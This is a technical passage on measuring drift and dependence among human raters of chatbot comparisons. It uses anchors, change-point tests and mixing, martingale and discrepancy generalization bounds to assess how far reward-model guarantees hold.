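The timing of the repeats determines which changes they can detect. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of annoying phrases, illustrates this. Its two raters labelled 1,000 sentences in two batches on different days, and each rater saw 40 early items from each batch again later in that batch. The more consistent rater kept 67 of 80 labels, changing only two to "annoying" and none away from it, which looks like good stability.

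Yet this rater found 5.6% of sentences from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no trend within either batch. Comparing repeated judgements could not reveal this increase because the rater judged each repeated item twice in the same batch. The increase is uncertain, since a test for a trend over the rater's whole sequence gave p = 0.07. In a later set that also contained sentences from AI-written papers, the same rater's figure for 2026 papers fell to 5.0%, while the other rater's rose from about 11.5% to 17.9%.

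To detect a shift between batches, a team has to repeat items from one batch in the next. It can then compare how many answers changed from A to B with how many changed from B to A. Random inconsistency adds about equally to both counts if the first answers were split about evenly. If the first answers were lopsided, even a rater with stable preferences may change more answers in one direction, so the team should also repeat items within a batch as a baseline.

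Repeats also require a large sample. If 32% of answers change on a second viewing, as in the small test of chatbot comparisons described earlier, detecting a net shift of 5 percentage points takes about 1,000 repeats. If only 15% change, it takes about 470. Raters are less likely to remember their first answer after a longer gap, but more of them will have left by then.

### Raters who share batches

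When raters come and go, a project can use the batches they share to put their judgements on a common scale. Zhang and Esposito, who analysed a firm's ratings of its AI interviewer, set out when this works. They write each score as

score = θₜ + γᵣ + noise

where θₜ is the agent's quality in batch t and γᵣ is how far rater r usually scores above or below the others. To separate the two, they need three things.

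- Within each batch, the project assigns recordings to raters without regard to difficulty. Otherwise a rater who gets the hard ones looks strict.
- Each rater's severity stays constant.
- Raters and batches form a connected graph, in which a line joins a rater to every batch they worked on and some path links any two points.

Suppose Rater A works in January and February and Rater B in February and March. The February scores show how much stricter B is than A, so the project can convert B's March scores to A's scale. If B had started in March, after A left, a fall in scores that month could be due to a stricter rater or a worse agent, and the project could not determine which from the scores.

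Zhang and Esposito could partly test whether severity was constant because two of the firm's raters shared nine batches. The gap between the two raters varied more than chance would explain (test statistic 19.0, against an expected 8 if the gap were constant; p = 0.015). The variation was small compared with the gap and had no trend, so they treat constant severity as a fair approximation over months, though a poor one for any single batch.

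A drift that all raters share escapes this method entirely. For any number cₜ,

(θₜ − cₜ) + (γᵣ + cₜ) = θₜ + γᵣ

If both raters become stricter by 0.3 in July, every score falls by 0.3 and the gap between the raters stays the same, just as it would if the agent had become worse by 0.3. Adding raters does not help if all their standards shift together, and new recruits may arrive with the shifted standard, as newcomers to Chatbot Arena did. Zhang and Esposito therefore have to assume that the raters' common standard did not change.

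γᵣ would cancel in comparisons, but differences in taste would remain. If A and B judge randomly assigned pairs from the same batch and B picks the shorter response more often, B probably puts more weight on brevity. Common drift is still ambiguous, because when everyone starts to prefer shorter responses, their taste may have changed or the longer responses may have become more padded.

The condition on random assignment is easy to break. Because Meta's raters wrote their own prompts, a rater with ambitious prompts would have seen different pairs from a colleague who asked for recipes. Stiennon and colleagues came closer to meeting the condition by drawing 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and having at least one rater who works on all the batches.

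### Frozen references

Measuring drift that all raters share requires a reference outside the raters. Chatbot Arena happened to have one because visitors kept voting on models that did not change. The share of "both are bad" votes on those models rose, and Chen and colleagues tested whether they could measure the rise on some models and use that measurement to remove it from others.

For each of 18 models, they estimated how verdicts moved from month to month, using only pairings of unchanged models that excluded the model in question. They subtracted these movements from the verdicts on the model's own pairings and looked for any remaining trend. For example, if "both are bad" votes rise by 10 points on a model's own pairings and by 9 points on the other pairings, the correction leaves a 1-point rise specific to that model.

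The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Each model's correction excluded votes on its own pairings, so the method didn't simply fit the trend it was removing. Three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a downward trend. In 18 tests at the 5% level, chance would produce about one significant trend, so a few models may have had changes of their own, such as new settings.

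The correction is better at showing whether a model got worse than whether the raters changed, because it removes anything that affected all the pairings, including a general move towards harder prompts. Chen and colleagues note that a saved prompt with two saved answers would be a stricter reference. They also suggest asking raters, for every comparison, both which response is better and whether each is acceptable, so that a change in either judgment can be seen separately.

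A developer may not want to subtract all the drift. If people now need more from a chatbot, the current standard is the right one for deciding whether they are satisfied. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the raw figure alongside the corrected one.

### Models in which raters change

With enough anchors or shared items, a statistician can drop the assumption that raters stay the same and estimate how they move. Uto's model of essay marking, introduced earlier, does this by linking each rater's severity in one period to their severity in the period before:

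βᵣ,ₜ = βᵣ,ₜ₋₁ + a random step

The typical step size controls how quickly the estimate follows new data. Suppose last month's estimate of a rater's severity is 1.0, this month's marks alone give 1.4, and the two are equally uncertain after allowing for a possible step. The new estimate is their average, 1.2. If steps are usually tiny, the model attributes most of the 0.4 difference to noise, and the estimate stays near 1.0.

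Severity cancels in a comparison but discrimination does not, so the more relevant model for preference data is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(kᵣ(t) × [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

Liu and colleagues hold k constant in a formula of this kind and treat it as a measure of the rater's effort. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) let discrimination change over time when raters score subjects one by one. Discrimination follows a smooth curve over the sequence of ratings, so it can rise as raters learn and fall as they tire.

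Mignemi and colleagues also allow for carry-over from the previous subject. An examiner who has just read an excellent essay may mark the next one lower by contrast. When an annotator compares two responses, this effect would cancel out if it lowered the annotator's view of both equally.

Such a model describes when raters changed and by how much, but not why. A fall in k might come from tiredness, vague new instructions or a loss of interest. As with the *Llama 2* ratings, if every batch contains only new responses, a smaller k and responses with closer scores produce the same choices, so how the change is divided between them depends on the model's assumptions. Adding anchors gives the model pairs whose difference in scores is known to be constant.

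Zhang and Esposito derive a rule for how often to check something that drifts in this random way. Let c be the cost of one round of checks, q the variance that drift adds each week, and κ the cost of each unit of uncertainty. When sampling error is small, the best interval between checks is approximately

√(2c / κq) weeks

They were writing about the quality of an AI agent, but the same reasoning applies to raters. If the variance added each week, q, is four times as large, a project should check twice as often. However, q is hard to estimate. Their own estimate was imprecise because most of the movement in their data came in a few sudden steps, which a model of many small random steps describes badly.

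### Finding a sudden change

If a developer knows when a guideline changed, it can simply compare the anchors from before and after. When the date is unknown, the standard tool is a cumulative sum. Write xᵢ = 1 if the rater prefers the baseline in the i-th anchor and 0 otherwise, and let x̄ be the average over all n anchors. The running total after k anchors is

C(k) = (x₁ − x̄) + (x₂ − x̄) + … + (xₖ − x̄)

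If the preference rate doesn't change, this total fluctuates around zero. If the rate rises partway through, the total tends to fall before the change and climb back afterward, so the change probably happened near the total's lowest point. The test divides the total's largest distance from zero by √(n x̄(1 − x̄)). For a long sequence of independent labels, a result above 1.36 is significant at the 5% level.

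If the rate jumps from 70% to 75% halfway through 2,500 anchors, the running total reaches about −31 at the midpoint. Dividing that by 22.3 gives 1.40, just over the limit. A developer who knew the date of the jump would have much stronger evidence, with a standard test statistic of 2.80 against a limit of 1.96. Without the date, a project needs up to about 60% more anchors to recover an 80% chance of detection.

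Recent changes are the hardest to find, but a developer who is about to train a reward model cares most about how raters are judging now. If the same jump comes after 2,250 of the 2,500 anchors, the expected result is only about 0.5, and the test will usually miss it. Checking every week, on the other hand, leads to false alarms. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm 51% of the time, so a project that monitors its anchors continuously needs a stricter threshold for each check.

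When the anchors involve several fixed sources, the developer can fit one set of Bradley–Terry scores to the labels before each possible date and another to the labels after it. The best candidate for the date of a change is the one where using two sets improves the fit most over a single set. The best of many dates will always look somewhat better than no change, so the developer can set the significance threshold for this improvement by simulating data with no change. Either test can also detect new models and new prompts when applied to ordinary comparisons, so a significant result is evidence of a change in the raters only if the responses come from fixed sources and the prompts are comparable.

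Both tests can be unreliable when labels are correlated. Suppose a different rater judges each run of 50 anchors, and labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05. When a rater who dislikes the baseline takes over, the running total falls until the next rater starts. The variance of the total is 3.45 times what the test assumes, so when nothing has changed, the test still reports a change more than half the time. In this simple case, dividing the test statistic by √3.45 (about 1.86) brings the false positive rate back to about 5%.

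## What dependence between comparisons costs: mixing bounds

Even without drift, dependence between comparisons weakens the guarantee for a reward model, because each new comparison adds less information than an independent one would.

Suppose a project collects 10,000 comparisons a day for 100 days, a million in all. A reward model disagrees with the raters on 33% of comparisons on busy days, when the raters hurry, and on 27% on quiet days. Each day has a 25% chance of differing in kind from the day before, so busy and quiet spells last four days on average. If the first day is equally likely to be either kind, every day has the same distribution, with an expected error of 30%. The sequence is stationary under shifts of whole days. The days are still dependent, because a busy Monday makes a busy Tuesday more likely.

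### How quickly dependence fades

Learning theorists usually measure such dependence with the mixing coefficient β(a), which describes how much the past still reveals about the future after a gap of a records:

β(a) = E[ max over A of |P(A | past) − P(A)| ]

The past means every record up to some point, and A is any event that concerns only records at least a places later. For each possible past, the formula takes the largest change in the probability of any such A that comes from knowing that past, and E averages this change over pasts. A sequence is β-mixing if β(a) shrinks to 0 as a grows. φ-mixing is a stronger condition that uses the largest change over all pasts instead of the average.

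In the example, if today is busy, tomorrow is busy with probability 75%, the day after with probability 62.5%, and the day k days from now with probability 0.5 + 0.5ᵏ⁺¹. The most we can learn from past records is whether today is busy, so β is at most 0.25 after one day, 0.125 after two days and 0.004 after a week.

*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) relies on the same exponential decay for Markov chains, sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. Dependence can also decay more slowly, as a power of the gap a. If β(a) were proportional to 1/a, doubling the gap would only halve β(a).

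### Independent blocks

*Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences* (Yu, 1994) extended classical results to mixing data by coupling the dependent sequence with a sequence of independent blocks. *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh) used this technique to prove the first bound for mixing data based on Rademacher complexity.

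1. Cut the n records into 2μ consecutive blocks of a records each, so that n = 2aμ.
2. Set every second block aside. Neighbouring blocks among those that remain now have a gap of a records between them.
3. Replace the remaining blocks with imaginary ones that have the same distribution inside each block but are independent of one another. There are μ − 1 gaps, and each adds at most β(a) to the change in any event's probability, so the total change is at most (μ − 1)β(a).
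4. Treat the average error in each imaginary block as a single observation. These μ observations are i.i.d., so the usual proof works with μ in place of n.
5. Bring back the other half. The training error for the whole campaign is the average of the errors on the two halves, so if it is too low by some amount, at least one half is too low by that amount. Both halves have the same distribution, so the chance of failure at most doubles.

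The developer still trains on all the records, because the gaps exist only in the proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate model then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + 2R_μ + √(ln(2/δ′) / 2μ), with δ′ = δ − 2(μ − 1)β(a)

R_μ is the Rademacher complexity for μ independent records. The bound has the same form as the i.i.d. guarantee, with an effective sample size of μ = n/(2a) instead of n. The 2 inside the logarithm comes from the fifth step, and the amount subtracted from δ accounts for the error from treating the blocks as independent. If the developer estimates the complexity from the training data, the last term becomes 3√(ln(4/δ′) / 2μ), with δ′ = δ − 4(μ − 1)β(a).

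### What a million comparisons are worth

Suppose δ′, the failure probability left after the subtraction, is 0.05. The table shows how the last term of the bound for the million comparisons varies with how long dependence takes to fade. Its final column gives the largest β(a) that keeps δ, the total failure probability, at or below 0.10.

| Dependence fades within | Block length a | Effective size μ | Last term | Largest β(a) |
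|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dependence | – | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | – |
| An hour | 417 | 1,200 | 0.039 | 0.00002 |
| A day | 10,000 | 50 | 0.19 | 0.0005 |
| A week | 70,000 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.004 |

The first row uses the i.i.d. formula. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (Lauer, 2023) restates the mixing bound with slightly different constants, which would give 0.035 for an hour and 0.46 for a week.

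An extra 0.039 is tolerable, but an extra 0.51 makes the bound useless, since random guessing is wrong only half the time. The complexity term, 2R_μ, also depends on μ. For week-long blocks, it alone would be about 1, because a large neural network can fit any seven labels.

To raise μ, the project has to run for longer, because collecting comparisons faster only makes each block larger. At 100,000 comparisons a day, a week-long block contains 700,000 records, but a 100-day campaign still has only seven pairs of blocks.

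Shorter blocks also raise μ, but they leave more dependence between blocks. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) derives the same trade-off for its own models. With busy and quiet days, week-long blocks add 2 × 6 × 0.0039 = 0.047 to the chance of failure, just within the allowance. Five-day blocks would raise μ from 7 to 10 but add 2 × 9 × 0.0156 = 0.28.

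The bound is extremely pessimistic for this example. When the states on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average state over a long period is (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3 times what it would be if the days were independent. The model's measured error therefore has a standard error of about √(3 × 0.03²/100) = 0.0052, or half a percentage point. About 7,800 independent comparisons would give the same precision.

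Under the bound, the same data count as seven observations. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* that dividing the sample size by the block length is right only in the worst case, when all the records in a block are identical. In the example, comparisons from the same week share little more than a three-point shift in the error rate.

### A condition that is hard to check

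The bound holds only if δ is larger than 2(μ − 1)β(a), so a developer needs to know how small β(a) is. Lauer notes that β(a) is often unknown and difficult to estimate from the data. The condition also prevents δ from being made arbitrarily small, which rules out the near-certainty that some applications need.

Researchers can check mixing for some well-understood processes. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, give Gaussian and Markov processes as examples. *Contrastive learning of strong-mixing continuous-time stochastic processes* (2021) proves that its processes mix quickly before applying the bound. A group of raters has no comparable mathematical description from which to derive β(a).

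Mixing time can be hard to estimate even when the type of process is known. Maurer (2023), in *Generalization for slowly mixing processes*, points out that for Markov chains with finitely many states, the amount of data needed to estimate the mixing time depends on the mixing time itself. For continuous states, he writes, we are limited to "educated guesses". A 100-day campaign contains 14 full weeks, far too few to show that the dependence between one week and another is below 0.004.

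The bound covers the model's error on a new comparison that is independent of the campaign, such as one made long afterwards. If the campaign in the example ends on a busy day, the model's expected error the next day is 31.5%, not 30%. In their work on stability, Mohri and Rostamizadeh instead bound the error given the training data, which is closer to what a forecaster wants. Their bound applies to algorithms whose predictions barely change when one training record changes. The proof can therefore ignore the last few records with little effect on the bound, which leaves a gap before the new comparison.

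### Bounds that lose less

More recent work reduces the cost of dependence in three ways, each with its own conditions.

Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, imagine a game in which a player chooses a model, or a random mixture of models, before each record. The cost of a round is the model's loss on that record minus its true error, so the player does well by picking models that look better than they are. The player sees each record only after a delay of d records, by which time it reveals little about the next one, and so cannot keep picking such models. If the player nevertheless does almost as well as someone who used the trained model in every round, the trained model cannot look much better than it is either. This gives

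true error − training error ≤ regret/n + ψ(d) + √(2d ln(1/δ) / n)

Regret is the difference between the player's total cost and the trained model's. ψ(d) bounds how much records at least d places earlier can change any model's expected loss on the next record. This condition is weaker than β-mixing, which concerns every future event, however little it affects the loss.

In the example, if the kind of day shifts every candidate model's error by at most three percentage points, ψ(1) is at most 0.03. With d = 1 and δ = 0.05, the last two terms add up to about 0.032, compared with 0.51 for the block bound. But the 0.03 does not shrink as the project collects more data. A delay of one day would halve it but raise the last term from 0.002 to 0.24.

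With a longer delay, the effective sample size is again about n/d. If ψ(d) falls by a factor of e every τ records, a delay of about τ ln n is enough. If it falls as 1/d, the achievable error shrinks only as n⁻¹ᐟ³. For a million records, that is 0.01, compared with 0.001 at the n⁻¹ᐟ² rate. Abélès and colleagues prove their result for the average error of a random mixture of models, and the regret term can be large if training moves that mixture far from its starting point.

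Ziemann and colleagues keep the blocks but use the variance of the records inside them. For a single model and independent blocks of k records, they start from a version of Bernstein's inequality:

deviation ≤ 2√(V ln(1/δ)) + 4bk ln(1/δ) / 3n

V is the actual variance of the average over all n records, and b is the largest value one record can take. The block length appears only in the second term, which shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. If the records in a block are nearly independent, V is small and the first term is almost the same as it would be for fully independent records.

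With week-long blocks, b = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first term in the example is about 0.016 and the second is 0.28. A longer campaign reduces the second term faster than the first, but at the same daily pace the second would take about 80 years to become the smaller of the two, which is far longer than any labelling project.

Ziemann and colleagues extend the approach from one model to a family of models. They assume stationary β-mixing data, a squared loss, and a family that is either convex or contains the true relationship. They also require that a model's rare large values stay in proportion to its typical ones. Developers usually train reward models with a logistic loss, and neural networks do not form a convex family, so the result does not apply directly to reward models.

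Maurer removes the multiplication by the mixing time. In his bound, a gap of a week reduces the 1,000,000 records only to 930,000, but the average training loss is replaced by the largest loss on any training record, excluding a small fraction of outliers. That works for a model that fits nearly all its data, but raters often disagree about the same pair, and no scores can fit both labels. The bound also requires φ-mixing and data simple enough for most new records to lie close to earlier ones.

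None of these papers deals with preference data, and no paper seems to apply a mixing bound directly to a reward model trained on human comparisons. The nearest work is probably in reinforcement learning. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (2026) assumes a related condition called τ-mixing and proves finite-sample guarantees for deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the value of actions.

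### Shocks that a whole week shares

Mixing reasonably describes events that affect many raters for a few days, such as a news story or a fault in the labelling page. Votes on Chatbot Arena show how much such events can matter. Chen and colleagues estimated that "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 points a month. The standard error was 0.07 when they allowed for correlation only among votes on the same pairing, and 0.18 when they also allowed for correlation among all votes in the same calendar week.

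The variance is therefore 6.6 times as large, as if the site had collected only 15% as many votes. The 95% interval for the monthly rise widens from 1.57–1.85 points to 1.36–2.06, which still excludes zero. A rise of 0.25 points a month would have looked highly significant with the smaller standard error, but could easily have been due to chance with the larger one.

Even a standard error of 0.18 could be too small. Grouping votes by week and pairing treats votes on different pairings in neighbouring weeks as independent, so it misses part of any shock that lasts longer than a week. A researcher could group the votes by month instead and see whether the standard error rises again, but 16 months is a small number for estimating it.

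Weekly shocks may matter less when annotators choose between two responses, because a change in strictness that affects both equally cancels out. Chen and colleagues do not report the corresponding pair of standard errors for the stronger model's win rate.

### Raters who come back

A rater's habits, such as a taste for long answers, don't fade in this way. Suppose 200 randomly drawn raters work in random order throughout the campaign. After the first month, a developer can estimate how often each rater picks the longer response and predict how often they will do so over their next few thousand labels, however long the gap.

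This prevents the sequence from mixing. The coefficient β(a) depends on all future events, including each rater's long-run habits, so over a long campaign it can stay close to 1 even if those habits are weak. The condition δ > 2(μ − 1)β(a) then fails whenever there is more than one pair of blocks. Rater turnover helps only slowly. If every rater left within four weeks, comparisons more than four weeks apart would share no raters, but 100 days fits only one pair of four-week blocks.

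A better approach is to group the labels by rater. Suppose J raters supply m labels each, so n = Jm. Let s² be the variance of whatever the developer is averaging, such as whether a reward model gets a label wrong, and let ρ be its correlation between two labels from the same rater. The variance of the total is the sum of the n variances plus a covariance of ρs² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of labels from one rater:

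variance of total = Jms² + Jm(m − 1)ρs² = ns²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the divisor in Kish's formula. With 200 raters, 5,000 labels each and a correlation of only 0.01, it is 1 + 4,999 × 0.01 ≈ 51, so the million labels are equivalent to about 20,000 independent ones. For a share near 50%, the standard error is 0.36 percentage points instead of 0.05.

Dividing the same million labels among 400 raters would nearly double the effective sample size, to about 38,500. The effective sample size also depends on what the developer measures. Raters may differ a lot in how much they like long answers but very little in how often they spot an arithmetic mistake, so the same labels can have a much larger effective sample size for measuring how often raters spot mistakes than for measuring how much they like long answers.

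The formula gives the precision of one average. To get a guarantee that covers every candidate model at once, we can treat each rater as a single independent observation, provided each rater gets a fresh random set of pairs. Replacing one of the 200 raters changes the training error by at most 1/200, so the last term of the i.i.d. guarantee becomes √(ln(1/0.05) / 400) = 0.087. With 20,000 independent labels, that term would be 0.009. As with blocks of time, the worst-case proof treats all of a rater's labels as copies of one another, but this version doesn't require a mixing coefficient.

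Some researchers describe dependence with a graph instead of a timeline. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) connects records that depend on each other and gives connected records different colours, so that all records of one colour are independent. If 200 raters each give 5,000 labels, and each rater's labels are all connected, the graph needs 5,000 colours. Each colour contains one label from each rater, so the effective sample size is again 200.

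*Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* (2019) describes the block method as thinning the data. The paper gets tighter bounds by assuming instead that the records influence one another only weakly. A project would have to justify this assumption for its own raters, just as it would have to justify mixing.

All these losses concern predictions about people outside the campaign. If the developer only wants to predict the choices of the same 200 raters, the raters' habits are part of what it is trying to predict. The million labels can then be independent given those habits, and the developer loses nothing by collecting many labels from each rater.

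### Responses that depend on earlier labels

In many campaigns, later comparisons depend on earlier labels, because the developer uses those labels to improve the chatbot that writes the next responses. A few unusual labels in the second week can therefore change what raters see in the fifth, and each later round of training can reinforce the effect. Mixing requires this influence to fade as comparisons get further apart, and nothing guarantees that it will.

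A martingale argument avoids the problem. Let yₜ be 1 if the rater picks the first response in comparison t and 0 otherwise, and let pₜ be the chance of that choice given the pair and everything that happened earlier. However the developer chose the pair, the difference yₜ − pₜ has an average of zero given the past. A running total of such differences is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

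average of (yₜ − pₜ) ≤ √(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

For a million comparisons and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.0024, twice the figure for independent data. It requires no assumption about how fast dependence fades. The same reasoning works for the loss of a reward model fixed in advance, but covering every model that training might produce requires an additional measure of complexity.

The argument bounds the error on the pairs that the campaign collected. If the chatbot keeps changing, the next batch of pairs will come from a different distribution.

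It also has to use the right pₜ. Ziemann and colleagues point out that for squared loss, the martingale approach requires a family of models that contains the true average outcome given the past. A reward model whose only inputs are the prompt and responses cannot represent a probability that depends on the rater or on whether the day is busy. The difference between the label and the model's prediction may then be positive on average for one returning rater and negative for another, so its average given the past need not be zero.

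### When dependent prompts do no harm

Dependence among prompts is less of a problem if the labels are independent once the pairs are known. Suppose a cooking programme becomes popular and, for several weeks, half the prompts are about recipes. These prompts are dependent, but if each comparison has a different rater, one rater's choice between two recipes doesn't help predict the random part of another's choice.

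Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a guarantee that fits this case. They assume that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the score is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the outputs of a language model's last hidden layer. Only the weights are unknown. If the training pairs are varied enough to identify those weights, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

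root-mean-square error of the fitted score differences ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / γ²n)

The average on the left is over the pairs in the training data, C is a constant, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the range of possible score differences. The slope is 0.25 when two scores are equal and 0.105 when they differ by 2. Allowing larger differences makes γ smaller and the bound weaker, because raters almost always agree on very unequal pairs, so their choices give little information about the exact gap.

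The proof starts from the gradient of the training loss at the true weights, which is an average over comparisons of the feature difference times the label's random part, yᵢ − pᵢ. Zhu and colleagues treat the pairs as fixed and need only the random parts to be independent with mean zero. Dependence between the pairs therefore does not reduce the effective n in this step.

Narrow data are still a problem because the guarantee covers only the kinds of difference that appear in the training pairs. If the two responses in every pair have the same length, the labels contain no information about the weight on length. Comparisons collected mostly on recipes can give accurate scores for recipes but provide little information about legal advice. A developer therefore cannot conclude from this result that the reward model will be accurate on new topics.

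Comparisons are also dependent when they come from the same ranking. When a rater ranks four responses, the developer can split the ranking into six comparisons. Zhu and colleagues show that training on the split comparisons still works, but n in their guarantee is the number of rankings. For example, 100,000 rankings of four responses yield 600,000 comparisons, but n is 100,000.

Returning raters break the assumption that the random parts of the labels are independent. If a rater likes long answers more than the true weights imply, the random parts of all their labels tend to favor the longer response. This preference does not average out over that rater's 5,000 labels, so the fitted weight on length depends on which 200 people the project hired. Busy days have a similar effect if they change how raters choose.

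Adaptive sampling invalidates the proof in another way. Suppose the developer shows more long responses in the fifth week because raters preferred them in the second. The pairs in the fifth week then depend on the earlier labels, so a proof cannot hold all the pairs fixed and still treat those labels as random. Zhu and colleagues point to similar guarantees from research on bandits, problems in which a learner chooses each new comparison using earlier results. Those guarantees allow for adaptive choices but have larger logarithmic factors.

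Developers usually train the whole network, which makes the score a nonlinear function of the weights. For this case, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound with an extra term that depends on the function's curvature and does not shrink as n grows. They leave open whether this term can be removed, even when the labels are independent.

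## Guarantees when the distribution itself moves

Bounds for mixing data usually assume a stationary process, as Mohri and Rostamizadeh's do. Every comparison then has the same distribution, so "true error" always means the error on a new comparison drawn from it.

An annotation campaign that drifts has no single fixed distribution. After a guideline revision, for example, a reward model has one error rate under the old guideline and another under the new one.

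Some bounds allow the distribution to change at first. Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion*, assume that it converges to a fixed limit and define the true error with respect to that limit. This assumption could suit a campaign in which new raters settle into stable habits after a few weeks, but not one in which the developer keeps revising the guideline or raters' standards keep rising as chatbots improve.

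### Measuring change by its effect on errors

Theory for drifting data replaces the single true error with the error in a chosen target period, and measures how far the training data are from that period. Let Lₜ(h) be the expected error of reward model h on comparison t, given everything that happened before it. Give each comparison a weight qₜ, with the weights adding up to 1. Ordinary training uses equal weights. The discrepancy is

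disc(q) = max over h of [L_target(h) − Σ qₜ Lₜ(h)]

In the earlier example of a reversed priority, helpfulness and caution conflict in 10% of pairs, and raters follow the guideline 80% of the time. A model that always puts helpfulness first disagrees with raters on 20% of these conflicts before the revision and 80% after it. If three quarters of the labels are old, its average error on conflicts in the training data is 35%, 45 points below its 80% error under the new guideline. Over all pairs, the gap is 4.5 points. No other model has a larger gap if nothing else has changed, so the discrepancy is 0.045. Giving the old labels zero weight reduces it to 0.

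Earlier work on drift used total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (2012) brought discrepancy into this field, a measure that reflects only changes that affect the errors of candidate models. For example, if the chatbot starts opening every response with a new greeting, the total variation distance between old and new comparisons is 1, its maximum. But if the candidate models score responses only on accuracy and length, the greeting adds nothing to the discrepancy.

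That advantage shrinks when the candidates are large neural networks. One such network might agree with raters 70% of the time on responses without the greeting and reverse all its choices when the greeting appears. Its error would rise from 30% to 70%, so the discrepancy would be at least 0.4, even though training would probably never produce such a model.

### The general bound

Kuznetsov and Mohri, in *Generalization Bounds for Time Series Prediction with Non-Stationary Processes*, combined discrepancy with mixing coefficients. In later work, Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, removed the need for mixing. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate model satisfies

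target error ≤ Σ qₜ errorₜ + disc(q) + complexity + ‖q‖₂ √(2 ln(1/δ))

Here errorₜ is 1 if the model gets comparison t wrong and 0 otherwise, so the first term is the weighted training error. The complexity term is a version of Rademacher complexity for data that arrive in sequence. The quantity ‖q‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It equals 1/√n when n comparisons have equal weight and is larger when a few have most of the weight.

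More labels shrink the last term, and also the complexity term if the family of models is simple enough. Training error levels off at a value that depends on how often raters disagree. The discrepancy doesn't shrink if the new labels arrive in the same proportions as the old ones. The table shows the sum of the discrepancy and the last term for the reversed priority, with δ = 0.05 and a quarter of the labels made under the new guideline.

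| Total comparisons | Equal weight on all labels | New labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.045 + 0.077 = 0.122 | 0 + 0.155 = 0.155 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 + 0.024 = 0.069 | 0 + 0.049 = 0.049 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.045 + 0.002 = 0.047 | 0 + 0.005 = 0.005 |

With 1,000 comparisons, including the old labels reduces the sum because it removes more random error than the discrepancy it adds. With a million comparisons, nearly all of the remaining 0.047 is discrepancy.

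The bound holds without mixing because it compares each error with its expected value given the past, as in the martingale argument for responses that depend on earlier labels. Some of the effect of dependence is counted in the discrepancy instead. In the earlier example of busy and quiet days, a reward model has an average error of 30% but an expected error of 31.5% on the day after a busy one, and those 1.5 points are part of the discrepancy. If the target is the wider population, the discrepancy also includes any difference between that population and the 200 people a project hired.

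### Why estimating discrepancy takes recent labels

Nobody can compute a model's error in the target period before raters have judged comparisons from it. Kuznetsov and Mohri therefore use the last s comparisons as a stand-in and split the discrepancy into two gaps:

disc(q) ≤ (gap from training data to recent data) + (gap from recent data to target)

The developer can estimate the gap between the training data and the s most recent comparisons, since it has labels for both. It has to assume that the gap between those recent comparisons and the target is small. If the distribution changes by at most γ in total variation from one comparison to the next, this second gap is at most γ(s + 1)/2, which is 0.0025 when γ = 10⁻⁷ and s = 50,000. For a million equally weighted comparisons, random error adds about 0.011 to the estimate of the first gap, before any allowance for complexity. A smaller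 s would make the recent data more like the target but the estimate noisier.

Better statistics can't replace the assumption about how far the distribution will move, because labels collected up to 30 June don't rule out a new guideline on 1 July. A developer who plans a revision can do better by first having raters label a trial batch under the new guideline. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) covers this case, where the learner has one labelled sample from the old distribution and one from the target. Its bound also includes a discrepancy term, which the paper proves is tight.

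*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) shows how to compute the gap between two equally sized sets of labels by training a model. To apply this to comparisons, the developer reverses every label in the newer set and trains one reward model on both sets together. If raters' judgements haven't changed, the reversed labels contradict the old ones and the model can do no better than chance. If e is the lowest error that any candidate reward model achieves on the combined set, the gap is 1 − 2e.

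For the reversed priority, the old labels agree with the flipped new labels on the conflicts, so a model can get 80% of the conflicts and half of the other cases right. Its error is 47%, which gives a gap of 6 points, the full effect of the revision.

A large network could memorise the combined set, making the gap appear huge. Measuring the network's error on held-out comparisons avoids this, but gives the gap for that network only, so the discrepancy could be larger. Anchor comparisons are still needed to find the cause of a gap.

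### Assuming only that total drift slows down

Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes*, assume a limit on total drift instead of estimating discrepancy. They assume that the sum of the changes from each comparison's distribution to the next, after T comparisons, grows no faster than Tᵅ for some α below 1. They also assume that β(k) falls at least as fast as k⁻ʳ for some positive r.

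Their method trains a new model before each prediction. It uses only a recent window of records, and only every k-th record within that window, so that the training records are nearly independent. They compare the model's error each time with that of the best candidate at that moment. Averaged over T predictions, the excess error shrinks in proportion to

T^(−(1 − α)r / (3 + 3r))

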